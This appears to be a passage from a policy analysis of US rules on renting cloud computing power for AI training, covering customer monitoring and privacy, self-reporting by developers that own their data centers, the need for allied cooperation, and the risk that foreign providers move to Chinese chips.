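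Rules that rely on lawsuits or on companies' own safety reports would need less monitoring. Shared monitoring also calls for caution, because a system built to find foreign customers could be used to watch domestic ones. Sastry and colleagues warn about threats to privacy and the concentration of power, and recommend excluding small-scale computing. Congress would have to authorize collecting records on American customers and decide which agencies could see those records.

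Cloud records would not cover every leading developer. Google and SpaceX own large data centers, so they keep the records for the models they train there. An independent provider has some reason to report a customer honestly to avoid a penalty, but a developer that reports on itself has a conflict of interest. The government would need outside auditors, or sensors that the developer could not alter.

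### Allied rules and Chinese chips

The United States can claim authority over many foreign data centers, but it needs other governments' help to enforce that authority well. For example, BIS has jurisdiction over the Nvidia chips that Nscale, a British company, rents out in Norway. But BIS cannot send inspectors into the data center without permission, and European privacy law may limit what Nscale can tell it about individuals. Norway and Britain could require Nscale's records under their own laws.

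Common rules would also help officials find customers that stay below the November threshold by dividing their work among providers in several countries. Only someone who combines the providers' records can see the total, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends standard reporting across providers. Allied governments would have to agree on which customers to report, how to identify a parent company and how to measure computing power, and then share the results.

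Tan expects objections from countries that would lose revenue and have to accept more American authority over infrastructure on their soil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has threatened countries that tolerate evasion, which may secure cooperation in the short term. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the October 2023 chip controls as a bet that partners would come to accept American rules before China and others replaced American technology. The November rule extends that bet to the cloud. BIS's claim to authority over chips made in Taiwan would weaken if manufacturers there found substitutes for American equipment and software.

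Tan warns that compliance costs might also lead foreign data-center providers to switch to Chinese chips, particularly in Southeast Asia, where the market for data-center space should grow 42 percent faster than elsewhere over the next five to seven years. CNAS's *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023) gave a similar warning about the first chip controls, that a blunt ban could damage American firms' market position and so weaken a tool for governing AI. A provider that switched to Huawei would usually be outside the November rule, and BIS would also lose control over the provider's other customers.

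For now, few providers can switch, because China has a severe shortage of AI chips to export. A Malaysian provider with a few Chinese customers would probably find it easier to drop them, or to apply for a license, than to replace its Nvidia chips. A provider that serves mainly Chinese companies has more reason to change suppliers when it can.

Beijing is already pressing Chinese technology companies to use domestic chips, so some of this shift would happen without US rules. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. Restrictions on renting computing power can still slow Chinese developers while Huawei's output is small. As that output grows, BIS will have to weigh the benefit of refusing each license against the chance that the customer will move to chips the United States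 cannot count or switch off.
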